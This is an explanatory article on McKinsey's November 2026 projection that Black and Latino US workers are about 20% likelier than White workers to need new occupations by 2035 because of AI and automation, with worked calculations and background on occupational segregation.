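# McKinsey's projection that Black and Latino workers are likelier to need new careers by 2035

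## What did McKinsey project in November 2026?

In November 2026, the McKinsey Institute for Economic Mobility projected that Black and Latino workers in the United States are about 20% likelier than White workers to need a new occupation by 2035 because of artificial intelligence (AI) and automation. The institute is a research group within McKinsey & Company, a management consulting firm. Gioino (2026) reported the finding in *Black and Latino workers are about 20% likelier than White workers*, an article for the business magazine *Fortune*. McKinsey expects AI and automation to take over about the same share of work in every racial group. The gap arises because automation more often reduces the number of people employers need in the jobs that Black and Latino workers tend to hold.

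The figure comes from a labor market model. It builds on a national estimate that about 11 million workers, or 7% of employees, may have to change occupations by 2035.

### The report and the institute

The projection appears in "Advancing US economic mobility in the age of AI", a report the institute published on November 19, 2026. Gioino gives the release date as November 20, but the 19th is more likely. A news article that gives the earlier date, EconoTimes' *McKinsey says AI may widen US mobility gaps by race*, was already online at 10:18 UTC on the 20th, which was 5:18 a.m. in New York.

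The November report covers Black, Latino and rural Americans, the three groups the McKinsey Institute for Economic Mobility lists as its areas of focus. Together they make up more than 150 million people, by McKinsey's count. The groups overlap, since many Black and Latino Americans live in rural areas. McKinsey launched the institute in 2020 as the Institute for Black Economic Mobility and later widened its work to the other two groups. Shelley Stewart III and JP Julien led the original institute and stayed on when it expanded. Lucy Pérez leads the work on Latino mobility, and Nora Gardner leads the rural work. Duwain Pinder, a McKinsey partner, spoke to *Fortune* about the new findings.

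"Economic mobility" here means people's chances of moving up, either within their own working lives or compared with their parents. McKinsey cites figures from Opportunity Insights, a research group that studies the subject, showing that about 90% of Americans born in 1940 earned more than their parents, compared with about 50% of those born in the 1980s. McKinsey is concerned that AI could make moving up even harder for groups that already find it hard.

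McKinsey has raised this concern before. Axios' *Researchers warn AI could add billions to U.S. racial wealth gap* (2023) covered an earlier report in which McKinsey expected generative AI (software that produces text, images or code) to change the routes Black workers take from low-wage to better-paid jobs. The institute also studies mobility apart from AI, and McKinsey's *National survey on economic mobility finds Americans share common aspirations* (2026) announced the results of its survey of more than 30,000 adults, run with the W.K. Kellogg Foundation, a charitable funder.

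For the November report the authors drew on three bodies of data, EconoTimes reported:

- research by the McKinsey Global Institute, the firm's economics research arm, including its projections of how far automation will spread;
- statistics from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency that counts jobs and wages by occupation;
- the American Community Survey, a large yearly survey in which the Census Bureau asks people about their work, their race and where they live, among other things.

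McKinsey mapped work activities, the separate tasks that make up a job, across about 900 occupations. It then compared the projected change in labor demand between 2025 and 2035 for different groups of workers.

The report also covers who stands to gain from AI investment. According to Gioino, McKinsey expects AI-related capital to concentrate over the next two decades in fields such as AI software, semiconductors, robotics and biotech. White workers are 30% to 50% likelier than Black or Latino workers to have jobs in those fields. This finding is separate from the 20% figure, which concerns who may have to leave an occupation.

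### What the terms mean

An *occupational transition* is a move into a different occupation after demand for a worker's present one has fallen. For example, a supermarket cashier makes one by training as a nursing assistant because stores are hiring fewer cashiers. A cashier who moves to another supermarket, or who stays and learns to supervise the self-checkout machines, has not made one because the occupation is the same. Learning new tasks within an occupation is likely to be far more common than changing occupation. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), the McKinsey Global Institute study on which the November report builds, estimates that new tasks could fill more than 15% of working time for over 70% of US workers, ten times the share who would need to change occupation.

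The press uses "new career" to mean a transition. The phrase appears in the headline of Gioino's article, although the text below it uses "an entirely new occupation", and in Scripps News' *AI could push 11 million Americans into new careers by 2035* (2026), which is about the earlier national study. Ramírez and colleagues write of a "transitioning worker". Some entries on a list of 900 occupations are so similar that most people would not call a move between them a new career. But the phrase is fair for most of the workers concerned. Gioino (2026), in *AI will create more jobs than it kills, McKinsey says*, reported that most of them would have to enter a different field, such as from retail to healthcare, at a rate of about 770,000 people a year. Over ten years that would be some 7.7 million of the 11 million.

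*Exposure* is a measure of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or affect. It does not measure whether the worker ends up better or worse off. Ramírez and colleagues give the example of electronic spreadsheets, which came on the market in the late 1970s and could do in seconds what took an accounting clerk a day. Clerks and accountants both worked with figures, so both were exposed. Clerical jobs built on manual calculation disappeared, but accountants stayed, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects accounting to grow faster than the average profession over the next decade.

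Exposed workers also differ in how well they could cope with losing a job. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, covers the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of US employment. Of these, 26.5 million have an above-median capacity to adapt, judged by their savings, age, transferable skills and local job market. A high exposure score alone is therefore a poor guide to hardship.

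*Displacement* is automation that reduces how much labor employers need. McKinsey's example is a routine billing question. The answer is standard, anyone can check it against the account, and mistakes are easy to fix. A company whose software handles such questions can staff its phone lines with fewer people.

*Augmentation* is automation that supports a worker, who uses the time saved to produce more or do other activities. McKinsey's contrasting example is changing a patient's medication dose. Software may gather the test results and suggest a dose, but a clinician still decides because a wrong dose can do serious harm. The clinician might spend the time saved on another patient.

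McKinsey projects roughly equal exposure to automation across racial groups but unequal displacement, a distinction some of the coverage has blurred. A chart caption in Gioino's November article describes the jobs "most exposed to AI" as predominantly held by Black and Latino workers. But according to the article's text, automation would take over about the same share of work in each racial group.

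### What "20% likelier" means

The 20% is a relative difference between two rates, not the share of Black and Latino workers who will need a new occupation or a gap in percentage points. If 100 of every 1,000 White workers had to change occupation, a rate 20% higher would mean 120 of every 1,000 Black or Latino workers. If the White figure were 10, the other would be 12. Without one of the underlying rates, the 20% doesn't show how many workers would have to change occupation.

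A rough calculation supplies one. It is not McKinsey's own, and it needs three inputs:

- **The average.** Ramírez and colleagues put the share of employees who may have to change occupation at about 7%.
- **The size of the groups.** The report's occupational figures imply it. Black workers hold 37% of jobs sorting and processing mail, which is about three times their share of the workforce, so that share is about 12%. Latino workers hold 43% of hand packer and packager jobs, or 2.3 times their share, which makes it about 19%. Together the two groups come to about 31%.
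- **Everyone else.** The calculation gives all other workers, including Asian workers, the White rate.

If the White rate is *r*, the Black and Latino rate is 1.2*r*, and the two must average out to 7%:

0.69*r* + 0.31 × 1.2*r* = 7%

This gives *r* = 6.6% for White workers and 7.9% for Black and Latino workers. The gap is 1.3 percentage points, or 13 more people in every 1,000.

The national estimate ranges from 6 million to 16 million transitions, depending on how fast employers adopt automation and how much that cuts their demand for labor. The table repeats the calculation for each end of the range, assuming the 20% ratio stays the same.

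| Transitions by 2035 | All workers | White workers (calculated) | Black and Latino workers (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 3.8% | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| 11 million (base case) | 7.0% | 6.6% | 7.9% |
| 16 million | 10.2% | 9.6% | 11.5% |

The pace of automation matters more than race in this projection. White workers in the high case would change occupation more than twice as often as Black and Latino workers would in the low case.

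The simplifications do not change the base-case result much. "About 20%" could mean anything from 15% to 25%, which would put the gap between 1.0 and 1.6 percentage points. Asian workers probably have a lower rate than White workers, since McKinsey projects slightly less displacement for them, and allowing for that would raise the other groups' rates by a small fraction of a point. The calculation also treats Black and Latino workers as separate groups, but in federal surveys people of any race can be "Hispanic or Latino", so some people are counted twice.

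Black and Latino workers would make up about 3.9 million of the 11 million people changing occupation, or 35%, compared with 31% of the workforce. They would have to change occupation at 1.2 times the White rate, and about 640,000 fewer of them would have to do so if the rates were equal. Most of the people who would need a new occupation are neither Black nor Latino. The gap by pay is much larger than the gap by race in the same body of research. Low-paid workers would have to change occupation at 7.6 times the rate of high-paid ones, Gioino reported.

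Although Black and Latino workers are likelier to need new careers, McKinsey projects that total hours worked will grow for every group between 2025 and 2035. Based on the jobs people hold today, it projects increases of 1.4% for Latino workers, 2.1% for Black workers, 3.4% for White workers and 5.8% for Asian workers.

The report's figures are projections, not measurements of job losses that have already happened. Ramírez and colleagues describe their national figures as model outputs "under a base set of assumptions", and the same applies to the racial comparison. The one observation of actual employment they cite, a Stanford finding about workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed jobs, concerns age, not race. The reported racial gap comes from the occupations people hold and the tasks they do there, so a Black mail sorter and a White mail sorter face the same projected fall in demand for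 mail sorters. Ramírez and colleagues do not say that AI treats workers differently because of their race. Bias in hiring software, or in an employer's choice of whom to lay off, would be a separate problem requiring different evidence.

### Rural workers

As with race, McKinsey expects employers to adopt automation at similar rates in rural and urban areas, but expects the effects to differ because the mix of occupations does. Physical tasks account for 34% of rural workers' hours and 28% of urban workers' hours, EconoTimes reported. Rural workers hold 28% of jobs as postal mail carriers and dishwashers, for example, although only one in seven Americans lives in a rural area.

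The gap in physical work is modest, at six percentage points, and its effect depends on robots, which cost more to install than software. Robots are making physical work easier to automate, but McKinsey says their need for capital and infrastructure may slow adoption. The 20% figure compares racial groups and does not apply to rural workers.

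## How does the model turn tasks into people who need a new occupation?

McKinsey breaks each occupation into work activities and estimates how much of that work employers will automate by 2035, how many fewer workers they will need as a result, and how much new demand will offset the loss. If demand for an occupation still falls, some of its workers will need a different one.

Ramírez and colleagues estimate that automation could reduce labor demand across the United States by the equivalent of about 36 million jobs by 2035. Gioino reported that growth would add about 41 million. The 11 million people who would have to change occupation are far fewer than 36 million, mainly because many occupations that lose work to automation would also gain work from growth.

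McKinsey measures labor demand in full-time-equivalent workers, so two half-time jobs count as one worker. The 36 million is therefore an amount of work, not a forecast that employers will lay off 36 million people.

### A worked example

Take an invented occupation, billing representative, with 100,000 full-time jobs. The model would treat it roughly as follows.

1. **Split the job into activities.** Representatives answer routine questions about bills, investigate disputed charges, arrange payment plans and calm angry customers.
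2. **Estimate adoption.** Suppose employers automate 50% of the hours by 2035. That is 50,000 jobs' worth of work.
3. **Separate displacement from augmentation.** Suppose 40% of the automated hours are displacement, such as routine questions that software now answers alone. Employers then need 20,000 fewer workers. The other 30,000 jobs' worth is augmentation. For example, software gathers the history of a disputed charge, and the representative uses the time saved to settle more disputes.
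4. **Add new demand.** The number of customers grows, which creates 8,000 jobs.
5. **Take the difference.** The occupation loses 20,000 jobs and gains 8,000, a net loss of 12,000. It has 88,000 jobs left.

The same calculation as a formula, with *a* for the share of hours automated, *d* for the share of those hours displaced and *g* for growth in demand, is:

change in jobs = 100,000 × (*g* − *a* × *d*) = 100,000 × (0.08 − 0.5 × 0.4) = −12,000

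Up to 12,000 billing representatives would need a new occupation. The number could be lower if some were going to retire or leave anyway.

Billing representatives in the example lose slightly less work to automation than the national average, but demand for them grows much more slowly. If 11 million workers are 7% of employees, there are about 157 million employees, and McKinsey's national figures work out to about 23,000 jobs removed and 26,000 added per 100,000. The billing occupation shrinks because growth adds only 8,000 jobs. If growth added 26,000, the same automation would leave the occupation 6,000 jobs larger, and nobody would have to leave it.

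### What technology could do

The technical potential is the share of work hours that existing technology could automate in principle. *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025), an earlier McKinsey Global Institute study, put it at about 57% in the US. The researchers compared what existing technologies can do with the level of human proficiency each task requires. They included technologies that had only worked in a laboratory, so an activity can count as automatable before any company sells a product that does it.

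The 57% covers full-time and part-time paid work. Yee and colleagues left out housework and other unpaid tasks, although machines could do some of those too.

"Agents" could do 44 of the 57 percentage points and "robots" the other 13. Both terms are broader than usual. In the study, an agent is any machine that automates nonphysical work, including ordinary software, and a robot is any machine that automates physical work, including a self-driving vehicle.

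The split follows from the kinds of work people do. Nonphysical work takes up about two-thirds of US work hours. Roughly a third of that work draws on social and emotional skills, which Yee and colleagues consider mostly beyond AI's reach. The rest comes to about 44% of all work hours, the same as the figure for agents.

Physical work takes up about 35% of working hours, and robots could do a little over a third of it. The rest mostly needs dexterity, fine motor control or awareness of surroundings that machines could not match reliably in 2025. A robot might move boxes across a warehouse floor but struggle to clean a cluttered hotel bathroom.

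### What employers are likely to adopt

Technical potential doesn't indicate when employers will automate a task. They also have to find automation worth the money, fit it into their operations and comply with the law. Yee and colleagues list policy, wages, installation costs and development time among the factors that affect how quickly automation spreads. Where wages are low, for instance, a machine has to be cheap to save an employer money.

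Past technologies spread slowly. Electricity took more than 30 years, and industrial robots took decades. Cloud computing was widely available from the mid-2000s, but as late as 2023 only about 20% of companies used it for most of their applications. Cost can also slow adoption. In 2025 an advanced, safe humanoid robot cost $150,000 to $500,000, and Yee and colleagues thought the price would have to fall to between $20,000 and $50,000 for large-scale use. Most humanoid robots could also work for only two to four hours on a charge.

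Even so, McKinsey now expects extensive adoption by 2035. In *McKinsey*, a *Fortune* newsletter article, Estrada (2026) reported that AI could automate more than half of US work hours over the next decade, including about 80% of those in office and administrative support.

"More than half" is close to the 57% technical potential. If machines became no more capable after 2025, employers would have to adopt nearly everything technically possible within ten years to reach that share, much faster than they adopted electricity. The projection more likely assumes that the technology keeps improving, so that the technical potential in 2035 is well above 57%. Yee and colleagues expected the 57% figure to change and said it needed regular updates.

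### Which automated work reduces the need for people

The model then divides the automated hours into displacement and augmentation. Ramírez and colleagues stress that automation does not reduce labor demand one for one. An employer who automates a tenth of a nurse's hours does not necessarily want a tenth fewer nurses.

As the billing question shows, displacement is more likely when an activity is standardized, easy to check, and low-stakes. If the activity varies from case to case, the employer may need someone to decide how to handle each case. If the result is hard to check, an expert may have to review it. If a mistake could lose a lawsuit, the employer will probably want a person to take responsibility.

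McKinsey expects AI to help managers and lawyers more often than it replaces them, because their work involves judgment, coordination and accountability, even though software can do much of it. Estrada reported that automation may also give these workers new duties, such as checking AI-generated work.

Displacement makes up between 36% and 41% of automated hours in every racial group for which McKinsey gives a figure. The national average, weighted by group size, is about 38%. Duwain Pinder of McKinsey told Gioino that the share does not differ much between cognitive and physical work. A task's chance of displacement therefore depends less on whether software or a robot does it than on how routine and how risky it is.

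Augmentation depends partly on what employers choose to do. In the example, automation frees 30,000 jobs' worth of time without reducing the number of representatives, because the representatives use that time to settle more disputes. If customers had no more disputes to settle, or the company preferred to save on wages, some of those jobs would be displaced too.

### Is the 21% of work hours automated or displaced?

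Press accounts of the November report leave the meaning of its 21% figure unclear. Gioino wrote that automation could reduce an average of 21% of current US work hours by 2035, then gave the displaced share of "the hours it takes over" for each racial group. A reader could easily conclude that employers will automate 21% of hours in total, with about 38% of those hours displaced. EconoTimes also wrote that automation could reduce 21% of hours, and traced the figure to the September study.

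The 21% almost certainly covers only displaced hours. If it covered all automated hours, displacement would be 38% of 21%, or 8% of work hours. That is equivalent to about 13 million jobs, roughly a third of the 36 million that McKinsey projects. Those 36 million jobs are about 23% of employment, close to the 21% figure.

The adoption figure also supports this. If displaced hours are 21% of all hours and 38% of automated hours, then employers automate 21% ÷ 0.38 = 55% of all hours, which fits Estrada's "more than half". Using the lowest or highest displaced share for any racial group, instead of the 21% average, gives 51% to 58%, which is still more than half.

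| | If 21% is all automated hours | If 21% is displaced hours | McKinsey's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours automated | 21% | 55% | More than half |
| Hours displaced | 8% | 21% | |
| Jobs' worth of work removed | 13 million | 33 million | 36 million |

Rounding could explain the remaining difference between 33 million and 36 million. If 11 million workers were 6.5% of employees, which rounds to 7%, there would be 169 million employees, and 36 million would be 21% of them. Alternatively, the 36 million might include some losses not caused by automation, since Estrada attributes it to "technological and economic changes", although Ramírez and colleagues attribute it to automation.

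### Where new demand comes from

Ramírez and colleagues expect new demand for workers as the population ages and needs more care, and as people grow richer and buy more services. Much of this demand is in what McKinsey calls the "human economy", meaning jobs that are often harder to automate and that employers already struggle, or may soon struggle, to fill. They also expect the growth of the AI industry to add demand for technical workers and for physical workers, such as those in construction, who will also be needed to modernize infrastructure.

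McKinsey also expects AI to create jobs that nobody can yet describe, as earlier technologies did. It bases this part of the forecast on historical precedent because it can't project growth for occupations that don't exist yet.

The 41 million jobs added exceed the 36 million removed by about 5 million, or 3% of current employment. McKinsey's November report projects growth in hours for each racial group that also averages about 3%, so the two reports' totals seem consistent.

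Aging affects the supply of workers as well as the demand for them. Ramírez and colleagues expect the country to have more jobs in 2035 than today but fewer workers, because many people will have retired. Even with a shortage of workers, millions of people can still need to change occupations, because the new jobs are often in different occupations from the ones that are shrinking. Much of the growth is in healthcare, construction and management, while the losses are mostly in office and administrative support, retail and sales, and transportation and logistics.

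About 60% of growing employment is in the best-paid two-fifths of the wage scale, while more than 70% of declining employment is in the worst-paid two-fifths. A cashier whose store needs fewer staff may live near a hospital short of nurses, but cannot simply start work there as a nurse.

### From lost jobs to occupational transitions

The model first offsets the work automation removes from each occupation against new demand for that occupation, so the total work removed greatly overstates the number of people who need a new occupation. Suppose automation removes 20,000 jobs' worth of nursing while an aging population adds 40,000. Nurses may have to learn new tasks, but employers need 20,000 more of them. The automated nursing hours are included in the 36 million, even though no nurse has to change occupation.

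If every net job lost in a shrinking occupation leads to one transition, the national totals roughly imply that shrinking occupations would lose a net 11 million jobs and growing ones would gain a net 16 million, for a national increase of 5 million. New demand in the same occupations would offset the other 25 million jobs' worth of displacement. Ramírez and colleagues likewise say that much of the shift would occur within occupations.

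Growth in office and administrative support does not keep up with automation. The group faces the largest job losses of any occupational group, according to *McKinsey research shows AI creating more jobs than automation displaces* (Catlin, 2026), an article by Catlin, the director of the McKinsey Global Institute, and Eric Kutcher, a senior partner at McKinsey. If employers automate 80% of the group's hours and the displaced share is the national average of 38%, automation removes about 30% of its work. The figure may be higher, since office work includes many routine tasks. Demand would have to grow by 30% in ten years to keep the number of jobs the same.

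McKinsey sorts occupations into 22 broad groups, such as healthcare support or sales. Catlin notes that many of the 11 million people who would leave shrinking occupations could find a different occupation within their own group. The often-quoted 770,000 people a year are those who would have to move to another group. That leaves some 3.3 million over the ten years who would change occupation within the same group.

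### Why the range is so wide

McKinsey's range of 6 million to 16 million transitions reflects uncertainty about the pace of adoption and its effect on labor demand. In the example, the pace of adoption corresponds to the 50% of hours automated, and the effect on labor demand corresponds to the 40% of those hours displaced.

A modest change in either the automated share of hours or the displaced share causes a proportionally larger change in net job losses. If employers automated 60% of billing representatives' hours instead of 50%, a one-fifth increase, displacement would rise from 20,000 jobs to 24,000. Growth would still add 8,000, so the net loss would rise by a third, from 12,000 to 16,000. Raising the displaced share from 40% to 48% would have the same effect.

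If employers automated only 40% of hours, the net loss would fall to 8,000. At 20%, growth would equal displacement and the occupation would not shrink. Slower adoption therefore reduces losses in some occupations and keeps others from shrinking.

The same arithmetic helps explain how the displaced share can differ by only a few percentage points between racial groups while transitions differ by 20%.

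### Retirements and ordinary quits

It is unclear whether McKinsey subtracts retirements and ordinary quits before it counts transitions. Ramírez and colleagues refer readers to a technical appendix for the assumptions behind the estimate. Their definition of a transitioning worker excludes a billing representative who retires, because that person does not move into another occupation. But the definition does not show how McKinsey converts a fall in demand into a number of transitioning workers.

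The number of transitions could depend heavily on whether McKinsey subtracts retirements. Suppose 20,000 of the 100,000 billing representatives retire over the ten years. Employers could get down to 88,000 jobs by replacing only 8,000 of those retirees, and no one would have to change occupation. McKinsey would record 12,000 transitions if it counts the whole net loss, but none if it subtracts all the retirements first.

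The real number would probably be in between. Employers do not always cut jobs at the pace people retire. One company may close a call center full of 30-year-olds while another, in a different state, cannot replace its retiring staff. Retirements would also absorb less of the decline in occupations with younger workers.

McKinsey's definition of a transition excludes young people who choose a different first occupation because demand has fallen. Someone who trains as an electrician instead of becoming a billing representative has no existing occupation to leave, but their choice helps the billing occupation shrink without anyone losing a job.

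Catlin reports that the 770,000 people a year who would have to move into another occupational group are 3.6 times the historical rate, which makes the historical rate about 214,000 a year, or about one worker in 700. That rate can hardly include everyone who changes fields by choice, so McKinsey probably counts only moves linked to falling demand. The comparison doesn't show whether McKinsey's future total excludes people who would have left a shrinking occupation anyway.

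If McKinsey makes no such allowance, 11 million is too high an estimate of how many people automation would force to change occupation. The comparison with the past would be less affected, provided McKinsey counted past and future moves the same way, because both figures would include the same kind of overcount.

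## Why are the figures higher for Black and Latino workers?

McKinsey expects automation to reach about the same share of working hours in every racial group, but to displace more of those hours for Black and Latino workers. Gioino reported that displacement accounts for 41% of automated hours for Latino workers, 40% for Black workers, 37% for White workers and 36% for Asian workers.

The differences are smaller still as a share of all work. If employers automate about 55% of hours by 2035, as McKinsey's national figures imply, automation would displace about 23 of every 100 hours Latino workers now work, 22 for Black workers and 20 for White and Asian workers.

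### Routine tasks and physical work

According to McKinsey, one reason is that Black and Latino workers spend more of their hours on routine, low-stakes tasks, which automation is most likely to displace.

Federal employment data fit this explanation. In 2025, Black workers made up 12.7% of employed people and Latino workers 20.0%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Their shares were higher among customer service representatives, who answer many routine questions (17.7% and 22.5%), and lower among lawyers, whose mistakes can have serious consequences (5.9% and 9.2%).

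Some routine occupations employ relatively few Black and Latino workers. Bookkeeping clerks do some of the most standardized work in an office, but only 8.4% of them are Black and 16.2% are Latino. General secretaries and administrative assistants have a similar makeup. These two occupations employ about 2.7 million people, slightly more than customer service does. Many White workers also do routine work, which helps explain why the displaced shares are only a few points apart.

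McKinsey also points to physical work, which accounts for 39% of Latino workers' hours and 35% of Black workers' hours, compared with 26% for White workers. EconoTimes reported that other groups are more exposed to generative AI, which more often augments work than replaces it.

But physical work probably explains little of the gap by itself. Suppose that automation reached physical and nonphysical work equally, and that the amount of physical work was the only difference between Latino and White workers. To produce displaced shares of 41% and 37%, automation would have to displace about 60% of automated physical hours and only 29% of automated nonphysical hours:

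Latino workers: 0.39 × 60% + 0.61 × 29% = 41%

White workers: 0.26 × 60% + 0.74 × 29% = 37%

That 31-point difference does not fit Duwain Pinder's statement that displacement hardly differs between the two kinds of work. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from how routine the work is, regardless of whether people do it at a desk or in a warehouse.

Some physical jobs would also be easier for robots to do than others. A hand packer handles similar goods in the same place all day, while a construction laborer works on a site that keeps changing. According to a McKinsey appendix described in NTD's *AI Could Replace 57 Percent of All US Work Hours*, more than 80% of hours in maintenance, construction and other work in unpredictable places involve physical tasks that robots cannot yet do. Latino workers hold 55% of construction laborer jobs, which means that much of their physical work is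 hard to automate.

If robots spread more slowly than software, as McKinsey says they may, the racial gap would narrow. As a rough illustration, suppose robots take over a third of the hours of physical work by 2035, about what existing machines could do in principle. If they took over only a sixth, and the displaced shares stayed the same, displacement would fall by 2.7 of every 100 hours for Latino workers and by 1.6 for White workers, cutting the difference between the two groups from about 2.2 hours to 1.1.

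### The occupations with the steepest declines

Black workers are overrepresented in each of the six occupations where McKinsey projects the steepest falls in labor demand. Mail sorting is almost certainly one of the six, since McKinsey expects demand for mail sorters to fall by more than half. EconoTimes does not list all six, but it also names hand packers, mail carriers and dishwashers, which are probably among them.

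The table shows who held these jobs in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, with three other occupations for comparison. The percentages in a row can add up to more than 100 because Latino workers may be of any race.

| Occupation | Workers | Black | Latino | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All occupations | 163.5 million | 12.7% | 20.0% | 75.7% | 7.5% |
| Postal mail sorters and processors | 52,000 | 43.5% | 16.1% | 44.3% | 11.2% |
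| Postal mail carriers | 371,000 | 24.9% | 14.7% | 61.3% | 9.1% |
| Hand packers and packagers | 582,000 | 20.2% | 46.3% | 68.5% | 6.2% |
| Dishwashers | 245,000 | 15.3% | 35.0% | 71.6% | 4.9% |
| *For comparison:* | | | | | |
| Postal clerks | 96,000 | 41.7% | 10.9% | 45.4% | 12.2% |
| Cashiers | 2.5 million | 17.2% | 26.2% | 70.4% | 7.1% |
| Software developers | 2.3 million | 5.4% | 6.1% | 51.9% | 39.8% |

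McKinsey's shares are a little lower, at 37% Black for mail sorters and 43% Latino for hand packers. Its figure for mail sorters is probably better, because the federal estimate comes from a household survey that includes too few of them to be precise. McKinsey used the much larger American Community Survey, as did Data USA's *Postal service mail sorters, processors, & processing machine operators*, which puts the Black share at 36.9% in 2024.

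The size of the decline in mail sorting is less certain. McKinsey projects a loss of more than half the jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects a fall of only 8.4% between 2024 and 2034, according to the careers site workxyz.pages.dev.

Most of the 20% gap must come from occupations larger than the four McKinsey highlights in its findings. Together, those four employ about 1.25 million people, less than 1% of all workers. If half of those jobs disappeared, about 600,000 people would have to leave them, out of the 11 million McKinsey expects to change occupation.

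The federal figures show how many workers of each race are in the groups that most closely match the three where Ramírez and colleagues expect most of the decline:

| Share of each group working in | Black | Latino | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 11.8% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 7.5% |
| Sales | 7.8% | 8.1% | 8.9% | 7.6% |
| Transportation and material moving | 11.4% | 10.0% | 6.7% | 5.1% |
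| All three | 31% | 28% | 26% | 20% |

By this calculation, Black workers are about 21% more likely than White workers to be in one of the three groups, and Latino workers about 10% more likely. The Latino figure understates the difference from non-Latino White workers, because the federal data also count many Latino workers as White. The calculation is also crude, since some occupations in each group may grow. Still, the gap is about the size McKinsey projects, even though the calculation uses none of McKinsey's estimates of displacement by race.

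Most of the difference comes from transportation and material moving, which includes truck drivers, warehouse laborers and hand packers. Black and Latino workers have been overrepresented in these jobs for years. In 2019, Black workers made up 23.8% of workers in warehousing and storage and 12.3% of the whole workforce, according to WorkRise's *racial inequality labor market and employment opportunities* (2020). For Latino workers, the shares were 32.2% and 17.6%.

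### How a few points become 20%

A gap of three or four points in displaced hours can lead to a 20% gap in occupational transitions because the two measures cover different jobs. The displaced share is an average over all jobs, including those where new demand makes up for the lost work, while transitions come only from occupations that shrink.

In a hypothetical economy, employers automate 20% of hours in every occupation. In one occupation, 60% of the automated hours are displaced and no new demand offsets the loss, so employers need 12% fewer workers (0.20 × 0.60). In every other occupation, 30% of the automated hours are displaced, which removes 6% of the work, but growth replaces that work and nobody has to leave.

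Two groups of workers, A and B, are identical except that 36% of group A work in the shrinking occupation, compared with 30% of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hours automated | 20% | 20% |
| Share of automated hours displaced | 0.36 × 60% + 0.64 × 30% = 41% | 0.30 × 60% + 0.70 × 30% = 39% |
| Workers who need a new occupation | 0.36 × 12% = 4.3% | 0.30 × 12% = 3.6% |

The average shares of work hours displaced by automation are only two percentage points apart, but workers in group A are 1.2 times as likely to need a new occupation. Both groups have many workers in growing occupations, where automation also displaces some hours. Counting those hours brings the two averages closer, but their loss doesn't lead workers to change occupations.

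McKinsey's displaced shares are further apart than the ones in this example. A four-point gap in the example would make group A about 44% likelier to need a new occupation, more than twice the gap McKinsey projects. McKinsey's projected gap is probably smaller partly because some of the extra displacement among Black and Latino workers is in occupations that will grow anyway. Nursing assistants may be one such occupation, since about 39% of them are Black and an aging population will need more care.

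### Who benefits from growth

Based on the jobs people hold today, McKinsey projects that total hours worked will grow more slowly for Black and Latino workers than for White and Asian workers. It projects growth of 2.1% for Black workers, but their hours would grow by more than that if more of them moved into fast-growing occupations.

Growth could be slower for Black and Latino workers because automation displaces more of their work or because there is less new demand for their occupations. Adding the displaced hours back to the projected growth roughly separates the two effects.

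| | Latino | Black | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected growth in hours | 1.4% | 2.1% | 3.4% | 5.8% |
| Hours displaced (calculated) | 22.6% | 22.0% | 20.4% | 19.8% |
| New demand (calculated) | 24.0% | 24.1% | 23.8% | 25.6% |

New demand is about 24% of current hours for each of the Latino, Black and White groups, so the slower growth for Black and Latino workers seems to come almost entirely from displacement. The calculation assumes that employers automate exactly 55% of hours in every group. If the true share for one group were 57%, its new demand would be about 0.8 points higher.

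The new demand for each group is in different fields. In the federal data, Black workers hold 27% of healthcare support jobs, such as home health aide, but 9% of management jobs and 7% of construction and extraction jobs. Latino workers hold 42% of construction and extraction jobs but 11% of jobs as healthcare practitioners and technicians, a category that includes doctors and nurses. Asian workers hold 25% of computer and mathematical jobs, more than three times their share of the workforce. That may be why Asian workers have the most new demand in the calculation, since McKinsey expects the AI industry to need more technical workers.

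White workers are also 30% to 50% likelier than Black or Latino workers to have jobs in the fields where McKinsey expects AI investment to concentrate, such as AI software and semiconductors. Private AI investment worldwide was nearly $345 billion in 2025, according to a Stanford figure that McKinsey cites.

The gap is even wider in software development. White workers are about 1.6 times as likely as Black workers to be software developers, and more than twice as likely as Latino workers. Asian workers are far more likely than any of these groups to have these jobs.

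Investment in a field only roughly predicts who will find work because of it. A semiconductor plant can cost billions of dollars and employ relatively few people once it opens, but building it takes many construction workers. Some of the new jobs could therefore go to Latino workers outside the technology fields McKinsey lists. Owners and highly paid specialists would probably still receive much of the wealth.

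### How the occupational differences arose

Social scientists call the uneven spread of racial groups across occupations *occupational segregation*. Schooling, discrimination and location all contribute to it.

Southern states ran separate and worse-funded schools for Black children until the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in 1954, and many districts took years to comply. Parents who had less schooling and lower pay could do less to help their children through college. The median White family still has more than ten times the wealth of the median Black family, according to studies cited in McKinsey's 2019 report *The future of work in black America*. A family with few savings may struggle to pay for a degree, and many of the occupations McKinsey expects to grow require one.

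The 2019 report found that automation would hit Black workers without a college degree especially hard, along with men and people aged 18 to 35, according to Axios' *Automation to hit African Americans disproportionately* (2019). But schooling is only part of the explanation, because McKinsey also found that Black workers had higher unemployment than White workers with the same level of education.

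Discrimination is another cause. Many employers openly refused to hire Black workers for better jobs until the Civil Rights Act of 1964 made this illegal, and less open discrimination continued afterward. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, assigning the names at random so that the résumés were otherwise comparable. Résumés with names common among White Americans received about 50% more callbacks than those with names common among Black Americans. Such discrimination can keep qualified people out of an occupation.

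People also tend to take the jobs available near where they live. If a city's main employers are warehouses and hospitals, its residents are more likely to become packers or nursing assistants than software developers. Racial groups are unevenly spread across the country, so regional differences in employment lead to differences in the jobs each group holds.

Immigration has shaped the jobs of many Latino workers. New immigrants may speak little English, hold foreign qualifications that US employers do not recognize, or lack permission to work. They often find their first jobs through relatives and friends, which brings more people into the same occupations. Latino workers hold about half of the jobs as maids and housekeeping cleaners, and McKinsey's *Race and the frontline experience* found that they made up 67% of employees in agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting. It also found that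 Black and Latino frontline workers earned 20% less than White frontline workers. Low pay matters because McKinsey expects low-paid workers to change occupation far more often than high-paid ones.

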